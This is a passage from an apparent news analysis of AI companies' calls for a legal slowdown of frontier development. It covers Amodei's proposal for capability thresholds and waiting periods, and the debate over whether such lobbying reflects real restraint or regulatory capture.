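Amodei asked for much more on 30 November. His essay proposed a federal law that would let regulators block dangerous models and would bar companies from training or deploying models beyond certain capability levels without matching safeguards. At first, a company would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to improve its successors. According to UA.News, he compared a related limit on using any new model for capability research in its first 14 days to the control rods that slow a nuclear reactor. OpenAI's statement a few hours later also called for limits, but did not explain the government's role or the consequences for a company that broke them.

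Unlike the voluntary steps, a law like Amodei's would bind American developers that would rather not slow down, and it would spare the others the legal risk of agreeing among themselves. It would not cover China, and the bill would have to get past a president who has rejected a slowdown.

### Do developers want a collective slowdown?

In a forum debate in 2025, one participant offered a test of whether AI companies are trapped in a race. He argued that companies that preferred collective restraint would lobby for international measures to slow everyone down, while going as fast as they could in the meantime. As far as he knew, no such lobbying was happening, which suggested that they didn't want a much slower pace.

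The behaviour he described has now appeared. Amodei wants a law that would slow his own company along with its rivals, Altman and Pachocki want common limits, and more than a thousand employees have asked for an international effort. Meanwhile, the companies have kept releasing stronger models, as companies in a race would. Nobody can now cite a lack of lobbying as evidence that leading developers are content with the pace.

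The claim may still have been right about 2025. Amodei says events in 2026 changed his mind, so he may not have wanted a slowdown earlier. The participant had allowed for such a change by saying that people would want AI unless they became convinced it was too dangerous. Even in 2025, though, companies' silence was weak evidence that they didn't want limits. A company that lobbies for common limits bears the cost alone and shares the benefit with its rivals, so some that wanted limits would have kept quiet.

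Lobbying can also have selfish motives. David Sacks, a former White House adviser, accused Anthropic in 2025 of "regulatory capture", meaning that it wanted rules that would protect it from competitors. Reed Albergotti, an editor at Semafor, thinks a slowdown would suit the companies financially, since each new model costs more than the last. Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which sells the chips, opposes a slowdown. The economist Alex Tabarrok disputes the charge of regulatory capture, arguing that capture usually happens slowly and behind closed doors, whereas the companies are making their case in public to voters who already distrust them.

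The details of Amodei's proposal only partly fit regulatory capture. He suggests rules that apply only to the strongest developers, which would spare smaller competitors. The waiting period would most hold back the company with the best model, because it has the most to gain from using that model in its own research. But a slower pace for everyone would help a leader keep its position, and Amodei leaves regulators to decide the threshold at which the rules apply.

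The companies' actions in Congress will be better evidence than their essays. A draft bill that Anthropic was promoting became public in October, and Anthropic's lobbyist promised changes after criticism. The changes concerned whether federal rules would override state laws, not the speed of development. If a bill with the waiting period reaches a vote, the companies will have to decide whether to defend it against their own investors. If they then worked to weaken it, the forum participant's doubts would be worth reconsidering.
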